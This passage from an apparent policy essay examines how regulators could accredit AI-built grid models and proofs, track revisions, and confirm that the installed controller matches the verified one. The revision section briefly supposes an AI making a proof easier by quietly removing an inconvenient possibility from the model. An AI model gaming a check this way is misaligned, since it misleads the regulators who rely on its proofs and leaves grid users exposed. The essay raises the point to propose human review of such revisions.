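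Ammann similarly distinguishes decision support, where a planning tool's recommendations come with guarantees relative to a model, from automatic control, which also needs a monitor and a backup controller. Ammann lists the dispatch of energy systems as a possible application of decision support.

### When the AI revises the model

DoD requires verification and validation of a model throughout its life, including after modifications. Since the file names version 3.2, a decision about that version does not cover 3.3. But the regulator does not have to start again each time, because some of the old evidence still applies. Which evidence carries over depends on what changed:

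| Change | Old proof | Old evidence that the model fits the grid |
|---|---|---|
| The model allows fewer possibilities, such as demand up to 1,100 megawatts instead of 1,200 | Still valid | Not enough; somebody has to show that demand cannot exceed 1,100 |
| The model allows more possibilities, such as demand up to 1,300 megawatts | Engineers must rerun it | Still valid |
| The AI reorganises the model and proves the new version equivalent | Still valid | Still valid |
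| A new wind farm opens | Engineers must rerun it | Valid only for parts that the wind farm does not affect |
| The developer retrains the controller | Engineers must rerun it | Valid only if the new controller keeps to situations that testers have covered |

The first two rows are opposites because a proof has to cover everything the model allows, while the model has to allow everything the grid can do. Narrowing the model makes a proof easier to find but makes the model more likely to omit something the grid can do. An AI that has trouble finding a proof could therefore make progress by ruling out an inconvenient possibility. The regulator should have software flag every revision that removes a possibility, so that people can review those revisions first.

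Old test results need more care. The 600 replayed evenings tested version 3.2, but engineers can rerun them on version 3.3 overnight. If the AI has seen those evenings since the first test, the regulator will need new ones. Measured error rates for a reviewing AI also stop applying when its developer replaces that AI.

Rerunning proofs may become fast. Ammann's programme is developing a database that would store models and proofs together, check each change as someone makes it without rechecking everything else, and record every change. This would help the regulator see what a revision affects, but people would still have to judge whether the revision was right.

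Suppose the AI revises 400 of the model's 20,000 definitions every week and the regulator's staff can review 300. After a year, 5,200 revisions will be waiting for review, covering more than a quarter of the model if each is to a different definition. If the operator uses the revisions before anyone reviews them, a 0.5% chance each week of introducing a serious fault adds up to a 23% chance of at least one in a year.

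The regulator could limit the operator to one new version every three months and require the accredited version to stay in use in the meantime. That gives reviewers time, but the old version may no longer describe the grid. The operator can delay changes it controls, for example by keeping a new wind farm disconnected until a version that includes it has passed. It cannot control when households buy heat pumps, so the accredited version needs margins wide enough to remain valid between reviews.

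### Confirming that the proof is about the installed controller

Even a perfect file is useless if the operator installs a different controller from the one it describes. The applicant may have sent the regulator last month's controller by mistake, or changed a setting after the proof. Ammann thinks supply-chain security, confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs could help an outside party confirm what a proof is about, but that all three need further work for this purpose.

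The proof has to cover the rounding in the program that will run. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds warns that conclusions about a neural network are irrelevant if they ignore this rounding. The proof should also either apply to the installed file or come with evidence that the compiler preserved the program's behaviour.

The regulator can then calculate a digital fingerprint of that file, its settings and its network data. A fingerprint is a short number computed from a file's contents so that nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same number. If the regulator compiles the program from its source code and gets the same fingerprint as the applicant, it knows that the applicant's file came from that code. Supply-chain security also provides signed records of each later step, from compilation to installation, which make it harder for anyone to substitute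 another file.

The regulator also has to know what is running in the control room today. With confidential computing, a protected part of the processor can compute a fingerprint of the program it runs and sign a report containing it. The regulator compares this fingerprint with the one in the file. The regulator then also has to trust the processor's manufacturer, which becomes part of the trusted base.

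If the controller is a trade secret, the developer could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For example, the developer could show the regulator that it has a valid safety proof for a controller with a particular fingerprint, without revealing the controller. The regulator would still need to read the world model and the specification, because a proof can be valid for a specification that doesn't ensure safety.

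A simpler check is to replay the controller's decisions. The operator records the controller's observations, its orders and any random numbers it used, and the regulator runs its own copy of the accredited program on the same inputs. If the installed program differs from the accredited one in 1 of every 1,000 decisions, replaying 3,000 randomly chosen decisions will reveal this with 95% probability. A program that differs only during storms would probably pass in summer, so replay should supplement fingerprints.

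None of these methods shows that the computer's wires lead to the right switches. Engineers have to visit the site, send test commands and see what moves.

### Which AI-built models deserve consideration

Dalrymple and colleagues would let AI systems write world models and specifications, subject to audits. They think that once a system is risky or capable enough, its developer should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in its safety. Ammann also wants AI to do much of the writing without people having to trust it blindly. Neither has proposed the accreditation file described above, but it follows their approach of accepting AI-built artefacts according to the evidence for them. This lets useful, low-risk applications start while dangerous ones wait. The main weakness is that somebody has to choose numbers like the 1% chance that next winter will be different, and an applicant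 benefits from choosing low ones.

*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) describes a future in which people state the properties they want and AI writes the program and its proof, so nobody needs to read the program. AI could also help people write the formal specification by translating between ordinary and formal language, and Kleppmann considers the danger of losing subtleties in translation "a manageable risk". That seems reasonable for a short property that its user can test on examples. It is less reassuring for the grid, because 13% of the contracts that AI models wrote from English descriptions in the study by Fan and colleagues were weaker than the descriptions.

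Others would largely limit strong guarantees to software and similar systems. In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, Quinn Dougherty expects specifications of human values, or even of mechanical engineering, to have loopholes that a powerful optimiser would exploit. Dougherty would instead have AI provers strengthen critical software, such as programs for logging in to remote computers. Even there, Dougherty treats a proof as one layer of defence, because attackers can use physical side effects that the specification leaves out.

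Dougherty also thinks proving large neural networks correct is hopeless, because the effort required grows too quickly with their size. This objection is weaker for a small network that only dispatches power, but the objection about loopholes applies fully to the grid.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson is sceptical of guarantees about physical systems but would find it much more reasonable to use formal models for very rough estimates of failure rates. This is close to accrediting a model for advice, with the doubts about it stated, but not to calling the same model "proved safe".

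Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software but does not think it can replace other work on AI safety. Machine learning will do some jobs better than conventional programs, so people will use it, and somebody must deal with the remaining risks. If a regulator refuses to consider any AI-built grid model, operators may therefore use machine learning with no written model instead.

The present evidence supports the sceptics on autonomous control of the grid, but it supports accepting the model for advice, with conditions, since the model can be useful without a guarantee about forced power cuts. The practical dispute is about how experts should spend their time. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they studied threats directly than tried to show that a world model was accurate. The two kinds of work partly overlap, because engineers need to know about the shared gas pipeline whether or not an AI proves anything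 about it.
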